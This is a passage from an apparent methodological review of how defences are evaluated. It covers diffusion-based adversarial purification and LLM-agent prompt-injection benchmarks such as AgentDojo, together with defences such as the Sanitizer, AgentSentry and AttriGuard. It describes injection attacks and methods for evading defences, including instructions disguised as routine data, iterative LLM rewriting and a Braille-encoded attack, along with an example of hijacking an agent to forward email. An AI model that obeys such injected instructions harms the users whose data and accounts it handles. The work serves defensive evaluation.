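An inaccurate gradient can make a harmful defence look helpful. Lee and Kim retested SODEF, a defence that doesn't use a diffusion model, on a classifier with 53.69% robust accuracy of its own. When attacked using adjoint gradients, the defended classifier scored 57.76%, about four points higher than without the defence. With exact gradients it scored 49.28%, about four points lower.

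Kassis and colleagues traced other errors to the attack software. Recalculating the denoising steps instead of storing them saves memory, but the gradients are exact only if the recalculation matches the original. In some earlier programs it probably didn't, for instance because the two passes rounded the time at each step differently. With corrected gradients, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in ten steps, on 256 images.

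They compare this with the 62.11% in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), but Lee and Kim had already reached 46.84% with their approximation. *ADBM* (2024), which used PGD with full gradients and many draws, got 45.83%. The sampling error on 256 images is about 3 points, so the three lower results agree. The settings weren't identical, but DiffPure's robust accuracy against a single attempt is probably no higher than the mid-forties.

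### One draw or several

Kassis and colleagues also object to judging each image by one random purification, which they call "statistically invalid". This is only partly right. One fresh draw per image does give a fair estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds, because good luck on some images offsets bad luck on others. But it can't show how the failures are spread. Suppose two random defences both have 60% robust accuracy when judged this way:

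| | Defence A: always right on 60% of attacked images, always wrong on the rest | Defence B: right in 60% of draws on every attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per image | 60% | 60% |
| Right in all of ten draws | 60% | 0.6% |
| Right by majority vote of 101 draws | 60% | about 98% |

An attacker who can resubmit the same image will almost always beat Defence B eventually. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that a single evaluation understates this risk. Kassis and colleagues note that a login system might block someone after ten failures, while a spammer can keep trying. They propose that a majority vote over several purifications is a better way to use the defence. Voting helps when most purifications lead to the correct label, as in Defence B, but a vote over ten takes ten times the computation.

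The results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on which rule the tester uses:

| Test | Attack | Rule for a correct answer | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | Right on one draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | Right on one draw | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, 10 steps | Right on one draw | 48.05% |
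| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected gradients, 20 steps | Right on all of 20 draws of the finished image | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, up to 100 steps | Right on all of ten draws at every step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, up to 100 steps | Right by majority vote of ten draws | 39.45% |

The last two rows used a larger classifier than the row with 20 draws, and the number of steps differs too, so the gaps between rows don't come from the counting rule alone.

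The 17.19% comes from a test that makes ten draws at each step and stops as soon as one of them fools the classifier, so an attack of 100 steps can involve up to 1,000 draws. Suppose an altered image fools the defence in only 1% of draws. Over 1,000 draws it would almost certainly succeed at least once, but an attacker who submitted it ten times would have less than a 10% chance of success. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) also warns that checking many candidate images with too few draws each can distort the success rate. To estimate the risk from ten submissions, a researcher should finish altering the image first and then score it on ten new draws.

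Clean accuracy needs the same counting rule as attacked accuracy. A defence that labels a clean image correctly in 95% of draws will get all ten draws right only about 60% of the time, even without an attack. If the clean figure uses one draw and the attacked figure requires all ten to be correct, some errors caused by the defence's own randomness will be wrongly attributed to the attack.

Researchers also disagree about EOT itself. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over every draw can give a poor gradient, and that an attack should concentrate on the draws where the defence is vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reran that attack with corrected gradients and a majority vote. It left DiffPure with 38.28% accuracy, against 39.45% for plain averaging, a difference of three images out of 256. It left GDMP, another diffusion purifier, with 25.39%, against 16.8% for plain averaging. On this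 evidence, plain averaging is at least as good once the gradients are correct.

### Fixed, fresh and recorded seeds

Testing a random defence involves seeds in three ways, and a setting that helps with one can spoil another.

A researcher fixes the seed to debug the attack. This holds the noise constant, so the same image always gives the same output and any remaining difference between two runs points to a fault. Kassis and colleagues found that their software sometimes chose different routines for the same calculation on the forward and backward passes. This changed the gradient by about 0.007%, an error too small to notice if the noise were also changing. Forcing the software to choose the same routine reduced the discrepancy to exactly zero.

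To measure a defence that draws fresh noise in deployment, the researcher should score it with fresh noise, separate from the noise used to build the attack. Otherwise the result overstates the attack, because the image was tailored to noise that the deployed defence won't repeat. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, attacked versions of DiffPure that differed only in how they reused noise. Robust accuracy was 67% with the same noise every time, 83% when alternating between two sets and 88% with fresh noise, so leaving a debugging seed fixed would have understated it by 21 points.

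Lucas and colleagues concluded from this that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising and not from the randomness. The evidence for that is weak, because their 88% is close to DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so their attack had hardly worked on the random version. Lee and Kim reduced that version's accuracy to 46.84%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested these defences without hidden randomness and concluded the opposite, that they rely on chance to avoid effective attacks and don't really remove the attacker's changes.

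Lucas and colleagues also recommend avoiding randomness in deployment where possible, because an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same image to a deterministic defence. If a developer follows this advice by fixing the seed, the defence should be tested with that seed. The threat model then has to specify whether the attacker knows it.

The third use is recording the seed so that someone can repeat the run. A program can start from one recorded seed and still produce different noise for every draw, so fresh noise can be repeatable. Recording separate seeds for building the attack and for scoring it helps another team keep the altered images and score them on new noise.

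### Why a slow defence gets a weak test

An attack with 200 steps, 20 draws per step and 512 images needs about two million purifications. At 10.56 seconds each, run one after another on a V100, these would take roughly 250 days, not counting gradient calculations. The same number of steps against the undefended classifier, which needs no averaging, would take about an hour and a half. Researchers can make these times much shorter by processing images in batches and using shortcuts like the surrogate process, but they are still under pressure to save time and memory. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) identifies the computation needed for full gradients, along with randomness, as a main reason these defences are so hard to evaluate.

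Researchers can reduce computation by testing fewer images or using a weaker attack, but weakening the attack is much riskier. A small sample can make robustness look too high or too low, and readers can estimate the likely error from the number of images. A weak attack always overstates robustness, by an amount that error bars don't capture. In DiffPure's case, the sample of 512 images added about 2 points of uncertainty, while the weak attack inflated the measured robustness by about 24 points. The re-evaluations also had to limit computation, so Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images and gave no error bars for their main results. The resulting uncertainty matters for small differences between attacks, but it can't explain a drop from 70% to 48%.

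The computing time needed to attack this defence hinders researchers more than it protects users. A researcher has to attack hundreds of images to estimate the attack's success rate, while a real attacker may need only one. Attacking one image takes 200 × 20 = 4,000 purifications, or about 12 hours on the same basis.

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, is the most extreme case that Kassis and colleagues report. It builds its output from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. Its developers claimed 92.67% robust accuracy, higher than DiffPure's accuracy on clean images. According to Kassis and colleagues, the original attack had no meaningful gradient because the software ignored the path through the guide. When they restored that path and used 128 draws, robust accuracy was 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% if one wrong draw counted as a failure.

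### Newer purifiers and other random defences

Much of the later work tries to improve the purifier. Lee and Kim proposed purifying in several rounds with a gradually changing amount of noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* proposed training the diffusion model on attacked images, and *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise. Kassis and colleagues developed a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels that random noise doesn't easily hide. It left DiffPure with about 3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 draws. The attack limits the perceptual difference between the images rather than the change to each pixel, so the 3% and the 70.64% were measured under different threat models.

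*TARO* (2026) tests its own purifier against the low-frequency attack. A version of DiffPure fell to 0.0%, while TARO remained substantially more robust. This is encouraging, but the test averaged over 20 draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 on the same dataset. *TARO* also reports that its purifier withstood images made to fool the DiffPure version, but this is much weaker evidence because it only tests whether the attack transfers.

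Some of these lessons apply to any random defence. Repeated attempts help the attacker whenever the answer changes between draws. Lucas and colleagues showed this for randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. Its robust accuracy fell with repeated attempts even when each vote used 100 copies. EOT is useful whenever the attacker can calculate gradients for the defence. Scoring requires fresh noise whenever the deployed system uses it.

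Other findings apply to fewer defences. The adjoint method's errors affect defences that run through an equation solver, including non-random ones such as SODEF. The missing path through the guide affects only purifiers that use a guide. BPDA did poorly against DiffPure, but it is still worth using against simple filters, where its assumption roughly holds. Lee and Kim found PGD stronger than AutoAttack in tests of diffusion purifiers, so a researcher with a different random defence would have to try both.

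## AgentDojo: task success with and without an attack

AgentDojo, the source of the email assistant example, scores the attacker's result and the user's separately, because an agent can obey the attacker and still finish the user's task. In the image experiments, a single label determined both results. AgentDojo is now a common test for defences, and NIST, the US standards agency, describes government tests built on it.

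### User tasks and planted instructions

The stranger's email was an indirect prompt injection because its instructions reached the model in outside material. *Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) distinguishes this from direct injection, in which the attacker gives instructions through the model's user interface.

Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated workplaces, called suites, each with its own tools and invented data. Within each suite they paired every user task with every attack goal:

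| Suite | User tasks | Attack goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In an attacked run, AgentDojo puts the attacker's message in the data returned by tools that the user's task requires, so an agent doing the task will normally read it. In the standard attack, the attacker poses as the user, addresses the model by name and asks it to do the attacker's task before the original one.

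With no defence, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a benign utility of 69.0%, a utility under attack of 50.1% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 47.7%. Newer models do much better. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised You'd Never Know* describes a competition in which attackers succeeded in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model, although an attack there counted as a success only if the user also didn't notice it.

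### What the injection detector cost

As one defence, Debenedetti and colleagues added a small classifier to GPT-4o that reads every tool output and stops the agent if it flags an injection. ASR fell to 7.95%, or 50 of the 629 pairs. But benign utility also fell, from 69.0% to 41.5%, because the classifier raised too many false alarms. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task in only 21.1% of runs. The paper's introduction mentions the fall in ASR to 8% but not the loss of utility, which the paper reports later.

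A stopped agent can't be hijacked, so some of the fall in ASR may come from the detector stopping runs without recognising an attack. With the detector, the agent failed about 40% of the clean tasks it could otherwise do. If the detector had stopped the same share of attacked runs at random, ASR would have fallen from 47.7% to about 29%. The measured 7.95% is far lower, so the detector did recognise many injections, but it stopped too many clean tasks to be worth using.

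*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) supports this with a new calculation from AgentDojo's published logs, covering 76 of the tasks. The detector had an ASR of 7.9% and a benign utility of 42.1%, compared with 67.1% without a defence. A tool filter, which has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside data, had an ASR of 6.5% and a benign utility of 69.7%. The two defences look about equally good on ASR alone.

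### Pooling clean and attacked runs

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two filters between an agent and its tools, which they call firewalls. The Minimizer removes unnecessary information from whatever the agent sends to a tool. The Sanitizer rewrites whatever the tool sends back, leaving out anything that looks like an injected instruction. Both are language models with a short prompt, so they also add time and tokens. With GPT-4o as the agent, the results were:

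| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizer | 70.01% ± 7.76 | 50.03% ± 2.90 | 18.15% ± 1.94 |
| Sanitizer | 74.09% ± 5.75 | 69.15% ± 2.24 | 0.00% |
| Both combined | 58.41% ± 2.61 | 58.59% ± 1.74 | 0.00% |

The Sanitizer alone has the best figures here, so a developer would probably choose it. But the other two rows show what happens when someone pools clean and attacked runs into one score. If *p* is the attack share, *C* the clean score and *A* the attacked score, then

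pooled score = (1 − *p*) × *C* + *p* × *A*

With a 10% attack share, this gives

Minimizer: 0.9 × 70.01 + 0.1 × 50.03 = 68.0%

Combined firewall: 0.9 × 58.41 + 0.1 × 58.59 = 58.4%

The Minimizer leads by almost ten points, but averaging over every run in the benchmark reverses the order. The version that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used has 97 clean cases and 949 attacked ones, so attacked cases make up 90.7% of the total. Averaged this way, the Minimizer scores 51.9% and the combined firewall 58.6%.

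The 90.7% figure comes from pairing each user task with several attack goals, and is not a forecast of how often attacks occur in practice. It was 86.6% when AgentDojo had 629 pairs, and adding more goals would raise it further even if real attacks became no more common.

The two defences have equal pooled scores where the Minimizer's advantage on clean runs balances its disadvantage on attacked ones:

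*p* = (70.01 − 58.41) / [(70.01 − 58.41) + (58.59 − 50.03)] = 11.60 / 20.16 ≈ 58%

### How uncertain the crossing point is

The 58% figure is rough. In the detailed results for clean runs, each overall score and its ± value are plain averages over the four suites. The ± values seem to measure the spread between three runs. If we treat them as independent standard deviations, the clean gap between the two defences is 11.6 ± 8.2 points, the attacked gap is 8.6 ± 3.4 points, and the crossing point is 58% ± 20 points.

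This probably overstates the variation between runs, because random errors in the four suites partly cancel out when averaged. But it leaves out the variation from the choice of tasks. If the 97 user tasks are a random sample of what people ask agents to do, each clean score has a further standard error of about 5 points.

Changing the attack or correcting the benchmark also moves the crossing point. Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated the experiment with an attack that names the tool the agent should call, and again on their revised version of AgentDojo.

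| Attack and version | Minimizer, clean and attacked | Combined firewall, clean and attacked | Crossing point (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard message, original version | 70.01%, 50.03% | 58.41%, 58.59% | 58% |
| Message naming the tool, original version | 70.01%, 54.86% | 58.41%, 60.50% | 67% |
| Message naming the tool, revised version | 72.55%, 64.04% | 58.39%, 66.52% | 85% |

In all three rows, the Minimizer leads at a 10% attack share and the combined firewall leads when all runs are averaged together, though by less than a point in the last row. So the reversal is fairly robust for these scores, but the exact attack share at which it happens isn't.

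### Attacks that disappear into the average

Pooling clean and attacked runs lowers ASR, because no attack can succeed in a clean run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list an ASR of 57.69% for the undefended agent. If 10% of runs are attacked, the attack succeeds in 5.8% of all runs, and if 1% are attacked, it succeeds in 0.6%. The detector's ASR of 7.95% is a fraction of attacked runs only, so a reader who compared it with the 5.8% would wrongly conclude that the agent was safer without a detector.

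A pooled task score leaves out the attacker's successes. In 100 runs at a 10% attack share, the Minimizer completes about 9.6 more tasks than the combined firewall but lets through about 1.8 attacks. The Minimizer is the better choice only if a successful attack does less harm than losing about five tasks. At a 1% attack share, the break-even point rises to about 63 tasks. Losing 63 tasks might well be worse than one successful attack for an assistant that books meeting rooms, but probably not for one that can move money.

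### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, points out that almost all the traffic an agent sees is benign. Most of a detector's alarms can therefore be false even if it rarely flags harmless content. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 tool outputs contain an injection, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless outputs. It raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are false.

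On a test set where half the outputs contain injections, the same detector would raise 47,500 correct alarms and 500 false ones, and only about 1% would be false. The fraction of alarms that are correct is called precision. If *T* is the fraction of injections that the detector catches and *F* is its false positive rate, then

precision = *p* × *T* / [*p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *F*]

Here *p* is the fraction of outputs that contain an injection. *T* and *F* each describe one kind of output, so a reader can take their values from a test and calculate the precision for any *p*. Precision or overall accuracy measured at one value of *p* can't be applied on its own to another.

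Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer caught 99.53% of injections with no false positives, for a precision of 100% and an accuracy of 99.82%. These figures imply that just under 40% of the test outputs contained injections, a far larger share than an ordinary user would encounter. Precision would stay at 100% for any attack share if the false positive rate were exactly zero, but no finite test can establish that. If the true rate were 0.1% and one output in 10,000 contained an injection, about nine in ten of the Sanitizer's alarms would be false.

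The reported zero for false positives is also hard to reconcile with the clean runs. Undefended benign utility was 83.02%, and the Sanitizer reduced it to 74.09% in the main table, or 67.68% in the detailed one. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer. They attributed seven failures to the agent and two to the Sanitizer, which had removed information the tasks required. Removing needed information from a clean output would normally count as a false positive. Attributing the other seven failures to the agent leaves open whether the Sanitizer contributed to them, since the undefended agent had the same weaknesses and did better.

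### Single scores for security and utility

Bhowmik notes that Agent Security Bench (ASB), another test of agents under attack, combines utility and security in one metric. According to Bhagwatkar and colleagues, ASB sets the utility score to zero whenever the agent calls the attacker's tool, even if the agent also completes the user's task. A zero can therefore mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it could but was hijacked, and those problems need different remedies.

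A single score that multiplies benign utility by the fraction of attacks that fail can hide large differences between defences. The Minimizer scores 57.3% and the combined firewall 58.4%, although 18% of attacks succeed against the Minimizer and none against the combined firewall. With the original AgentDojo figures, GPT-4o scores 36% with no defence and 38% with the detector, even though the undefended agent is easy to hijack and the agent with the detector fails most of its ordinary tasks.

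Any formula that combines these metrics into a single score weights lost tasks against successful attacks, usually without justifying the weights. A single score can still be useful for a quick ranking, as long as benign utility, utility under attack and attack success rate (ASR) are reported with it.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Separate scores help only if the scoring rules are sound. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found two faults in how AgentDojo scores user tasks. One is that some injections overwrite information the task requires. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's message replaces the amount and the account number, so no agent could pay the bill, even one that ignored the attacker.

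Some success rules are also too rigid. In a Slack task, the agent has to send Alice a summary of an article, and the rule requires her inbox to contain exactly one new message. If the attacker also gets the agent to send Alice a link, the user's task counts as a failure even if she received the summary.

Correcting these faults raised the undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.87% to 72.19%, while benign utility changed little, from 83.02% to 81.97%. The gap between the two fell from about 22 percentage points to 10, so faults in the test had caused more than half of the apparent damage from the attack.

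The correction to the Slack rule is debatable, because Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as completing the task without harmful side effects, and sending Alice an extra phishing link is surely one. But AgentDojo doesn't apply that definition consistently. *CommandSans* (2025) reports an ASR of 92.38% and a utility under attack of 63.81% for undefended GPT-4o on the Slack suite. These add up to 156%, so at least 56% of the runs must have counted as successes for both the user and the attacker. The correction makes the rules more uniform, but utility under attack then doesn't measure the fraction of tasks completed safely.

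ASB had a larger fault. It added the attacker's tool to the agent's selection even if the agent hadn't chosen it, then counted use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the undefended ASR fell from 67.5% to 9.25%. (Their summary table gives 73.58% as the starting figure, but the detailed results list that number under a defence that puts markers around tool outputs.) Utility scores were also easy to inflate. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on clean runs by calling every available tool.

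InjecAgent, an older benchmark, has no utility score, so its results cannot show how much a defence reduces utility. With GPT-4o, an injection detector had an ASR of 0.0% against InjecAgent's enhanced attacks, the same as the Sanitizer. A defence that deleted every tool output would presumably do as well. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, a detector also stopped every attack, but benign utility fell from 51.73% to 6.90%.

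The other main complaint is that the attacks are too weak. To test this, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the Slack suite in three stages, moving on only when the previous stage failed:

1. They used an existing AgentDojo attack, which never beat the Sanitizer.
2. They disguised the instruction as routine information, sometimes next to an obvious fake attack for the defence to remove. This added 12.5 points to ASR.
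3. They had a language model rewrite the attack up to ten times, using feedback from the defence. This added another 17.5 points.

The Sanitizer's ASR on this suite therefore rose from 0% to 30%. PromptArmor's, a defence that asks a language model to find and delete injections, rose from 8% to 75.5%. In a separate test, the researchers wrote an attack in Braille. The Sanitizer translated it into English and passed it to the agent, which made the attacker's hotel booking. The perfect security claimed in the study's abstract holds only against the benchmarks' own attacks, and even there ASB is an exception, with an ASR of 16.33%.

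*AutoDojo* (2026), which generates attacks automatically, shows that a defence can greatly reduce benign utility and still let attacks through. On a different set of agent tasks, a ProtectAI detector cut GPT-4o-mini's benign utility from 46.7% to 1.7%. With the detector in place, ASR was 8.2% under fixed attacks and 19.1% under the generated ones.

### Why the undefended scores differ

Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured a benign utility of 83.02% for undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 14 points above the 69.0% in the original paper. They don't explain the gap.

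The averaging rule accounts for a small part. *DRIFT* (2025) and *CommandSans* give undefended GPT-4o identical clean scores in each suite: 75% on Banking, 80.95% on Slack, 65% on Travel and 62.5% on Workspace. Both probably reused AgentDojo's published runs. But they average them differently, and neither follows the original paper:

| Source | How it averages | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
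| Debenedetti and colleagues | Every attack pair counts equally, 629 pairs | 69.00% | 47.69% |
| *DRIFT* | Every suite counts equally | 70.86% | 51.68% |
| *CommandSans* | Every task counts equally for utility, and every one of 949 pairs for ASR | 69.07% | 34.67% |

Weighting the suites equally, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues do, raises the original score by less than 2 points. About 12 points remain.

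They also used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, while the original used one from May. The benchmark had changed too. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* lists fixes to tasks and to inconsistencies between benchmark versions, and a change log from Safety CLI mentions a fix to the Travel suite that created a new version. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the software, added Workspace goals about large-scale data theft, which the main project then adopted. This fits the growth from 629 to 949 pairs, because eight extra goals for each of the 40 Workspace tasks would add 320 pairs.

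New attack goals can't affect clean runs, but a newer model and repaired tasks both could. Scores rose by 10 to 17 points in every suite, so the Travel repair can't explain the whole increase. Chance may also have contributed. The original paper reports a margin of ±3.61 points for its 69.00%, which is what the usual formula gives for 629 independent runs. There were only 97 clean tasks, for which the margin would be about 9 points. Running the old model on the new tasks, or the new model on the old ones, would separate the effect of the model from that of the tasks.

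Enlarging the benchmark lowered the ASR. On Workspace, the ASR fell from 40.42% in *DRIFT* to 22.5% in *CommandSans*, apparently because the added goals were harder to achieve. This drop reduced the overall ASR from 47.69% to 34.67%, although the agent was the same.

This makes it risky to copy rows from one paper into another. The firewall study's main results table has a row for each of AgentDojo's own defences, and the figures that can be compared match the original paper's, including the margins. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tool filter slightly improved benign utility, from 69.0% to 73.13%. The same 73.13% looks like a loss of ten points beside the firewall study's new baseline of 83.02%, although the filter had not changed.

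Even the undefended row seems to combine results from two sources. Its 83.02% comes from the new runs, but its utility under attack (50.01%) and ASR (57.69%) match the original paper, which reports the ASR for that attack as 47.69% in one table and 57.7% in another. The margins beside these two figures, ±2.59 and ±3.07, match new runs with a different attack, where utility was 60.87% and ASR was 34.22%. On the revised benchmark, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen3-32B have identical Workspace scores in four rows, including the ± values, so someone probably pasted one model's results into the other's.

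Reusing old results is fine if the model version, benchmark version, tasks, attack and averaging rule all match. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* meets this standard by recalculating every built-in defence from the logs on its own 76 tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes later comparisons easier by specifying AgentDojo version 1.2.2, the dated model version and five repeats. If any of the conditions differ, researchers have to rerun the undefended baseline, which needn't be expensive. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that all 97 clean tasks cost about $4 with GPT-4o, and the 629 attacked runs about $35.

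### Mixed traffic in a deployment test

There is a good case for mixing clean and attacked runs when testing a system before release, because users will meet both and some problems appear only when the two occur together. For example, a reviewer who has dismissed 900 false alarms may well dismiss the next real one. AgentDojo starts each task afresh, so it would miss injections that take effect after the task that brought them in. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a real user may give an agent several tasks in one session. An attacker could then inject an instruction to wait for a later task that requires the tools the attack needs.

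Testers can mix clean and attacked runs without pooling the scores. They can label every run and report the results by type, with a separate label for clean tasks that follow an injection in the same session. Without labels, a pooled score of 60% when 10% of runs are attacked could come from an agent that completes 67% of clean tasks and none under attack, or from one that completes 56% of clean tasks and every task under attack.

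Labels are hardest to get from live traffic, where an attack that nobody notices looks like a clean run. Testers can plant some injections themselves so that they know the labels for those runs. They should plant more than the expected attack share. In 10,000 runs at a realistic share of 0.1%, only ten would be attacked, and two successes out of ten are compatible with a true ASR from about 3% to 56%. It is better to measure enough clean and attacked runs separately, then use the pooling formula to estimate results for whatever attack share the operator expects.

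## AgentSentry and AttriGuard: latency and tokens on clean and attacked runs

AgentSentry and AttriGuard both protect agents from indirect prompt injection by rerunning the agent's next step under altered conditions, which takes time and tokens even when nobody attacks. The two teams measured this overhead differently, so a reader who compares their published ratios could easily misjudge which defence has the lower overhead.

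### How each defence checks an action

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, start from the idea that an action caused by an injected instruction should disappear when the instruction does. In one of their examples, a user asks for a lunch event, and a calendar entry tells the agent to forward the user's unread email to a stranger. After each tool output, AgentSentry saves the agent's current state and compares the agent's next action from there under four conditions:

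| | Data as received | Data with suspect instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | What the agent is about to do | Whether it would still do so |
| A fixed test prompt instead of the request | What the data is trying to make it do | Whether that action disappears |

The test prompt instructs the model to quote any passages that try to control it, and a simple program removes them. If both actions disappear after the removal, AgentSentry classifies the agent as hijacked. In the lunch example, this happened when the agent was about to read the unread email. AgentSentry also looks for gradual changes over three consecutive tool outputs. The model only proposes actions during these checks, so the user's accounts don't change. The agent then continues its task from the cleaned data.

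On a clean run, AgentSentry should need about one extra model call per tool output to cover all four conditions. The agent's original proposal serves as the first, and if there is nothing to remove, the results for the original data can be reused for the cleaned data. The measurements fit this estimate. Undefended agents made 4.49 calls per clean task, which leaves about 3.49 rounds of tool output before the final answer, and AgentSentry added 3.55 calls, or about one per round.

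*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, to rewrite each new tool output in less commanding language. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The agent then chooses its next step again using the rewritten output. If it proposes the same tool with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. If the agent doesn't propose that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. Each step can therefore need a rewrite, a replay and sometimes a judgement.

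Letting the agent work from the rewritten data alone would take less compute, but rewriting can lose details the task needs. When He et al. tried this, benign utility fell from 70.59% to 61.76%.

Both defences stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo in their developers' own tests. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested AttriGuard with a different agent model, Qwen3-Max, 7.26% of attacks succeeded.

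### AgentSentry's separate costs

Zhang, Xu and colleagues report clean and attacked costs separately, which makes AgentSentry's overhead much easier to interpret. These are means per run with Qwen3-Max:

| | Undefended | AgentSentry | Increase (calculated) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked: latency | 26.37 s | 50.10 s | 23.73 s | 1.90 |
| Attacked: model calls | 4.53 | 9.59 | 5.06 | 2.12 |
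| Attacked: tokens | 13,797 | 27,480 | 13,683 | 1.99 |
| Clean: latency | 17.09 s | 37.95 s | 20.86 s | 2.22 |
| Clean: model calls | 4.49 | 8.04 | 3.55 | 1.79 |
| Clean: tokens | 4,654 | 11,698 | 7,044 | 2.51 |

AgentSentry adds about three seconds more to attacked runs than to clean ones, but its latency ratio is larger on clean runs because the undefended clean runs are shorter. Token use follows the same pattern, while model calls show both a larger increase and a larger ratio under attack. Reporting only that AgentSentry roughly doubles resource use would hide these differences.

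The clean and attacked sets don't cover the same tasks. The attacked set has 560 runs, which pair each of 40 Workspace tasks with 14 attack goals. The clean set has all 97 AgentDojo tasks, 40 of which are from Workspace. Comparing the defended and undefended agents within either set is fair, but differences between the sets could come from the tasks as well as the attack.

The tasks probably matter a lot. Undefended agents made almost the same number of calls in both sets, but each call averaged about 3,050 tokens on attacked runs and 1,040 on clean ones. Workspace agents read emails and files and have 27 tools, compared with 11 each in Banking and Slack. An agent normally receives the tool descriptions with every call. Reporting clean costs for the 40 Workspace tasks alone would separate the effect of the attack from that of the tasks.

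For most users, the clean figures matter more. AgentSentry intervened on only 4 of the 97 clean tasks, so most of the added delay came from checks that found nothing wrong. If 1% of runs are attacked, the pooling formula from the previous section gives a mean added delay of 20.9 seconds, practically the same as the clean figure.

### An undefended baseline can be too expensive

He and colleagues measured costs only under attack, using messages that name the tool the agent should call. Some of their results with Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

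| Defence | Mean latency | Main agent's tokens, input plus output | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.48 s | 12,735 | 33.22% |
| PIGuard | 6.66 s | 4,467 | 11.00% |
| PromptArmor | 21.05 s | 6,937 | 50.45% |
| AttriGuard | 32.40 s | 13,575 | 52.83% |
| CaMeL | 165.47 s | 149,299 | 42.18% |

AttriGuard runs the agent twice at each step, but its reported increase in tokens on Gemini is only 7%. With Llama 3.3 70B, the tokens doubled, from 23,237 to 46,384. He et al. explain the small increase on Gemini by pointing out that the undefended agent also uses tokens to carry out the attacker's task. Suppose an ordinary task takes 6,000 tokens and the attacker's task takes another 6,000. A defence that doubles the ordinary work and blocks the attack uses 12,000 tokens, which is the same as the undefended agent uses under attack but twice what it uses on a clean run.

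This explanation is sound in principle, but it may not account for the whole effect. If AttriGuard doubles the agent's work, its 13,575 tokens imply about 6,800 for an ordinary run, and the attack must have added about 5,900 to the average undefended run. If that increase came only from the 32.88% of attacks that succeeded, each would have added about 18,000 tokens, more than two and a half times what an ordinary run uses. Failed attacks can also waste tokens, but a clean baseline would settle whether the explanation is sufficient.

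The token count also leaves out the calls to GPT-4.1-mini for rewriting and judging, which the latency includes, so it can be misleading. With PromptArmor, the main agent used 46% fewer tokens than the undefended agent, but the whole system took 83% longer, partly because the calls that find and delete injections are counted only in the latency.

An attack can also increase the baseline's token use without giving the agent extra work. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks hidden in tool descriptions, which an agent reads when it chooses a tool. On AgentDojo, an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent used 0.84 million tokens for all the clean tasks and 1.61 million for the attacked ones, though only about 10% of attacks succeeded. Much of the increase probably came from the attack text, which Shi and colleagues added to about 40% of the tools. The undefended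 agent was slightly faster under attack in three of the four suites, which supports this explanation.

The Tool-Guard defence has the agent plan separately with two groups of tools, so that a poisoned description in one group can't affect how the agent uses tools in the other. It added 0.38 million tokens on clean runs and 0.63 million on attacked runs, but the ratios were 1.45 and 1.39. AgentSentry shows the same pattern, but with a mismatch between suites that Tool-Guard's results don't have.

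### CaMeL, the Sanitizer and chatbot defences

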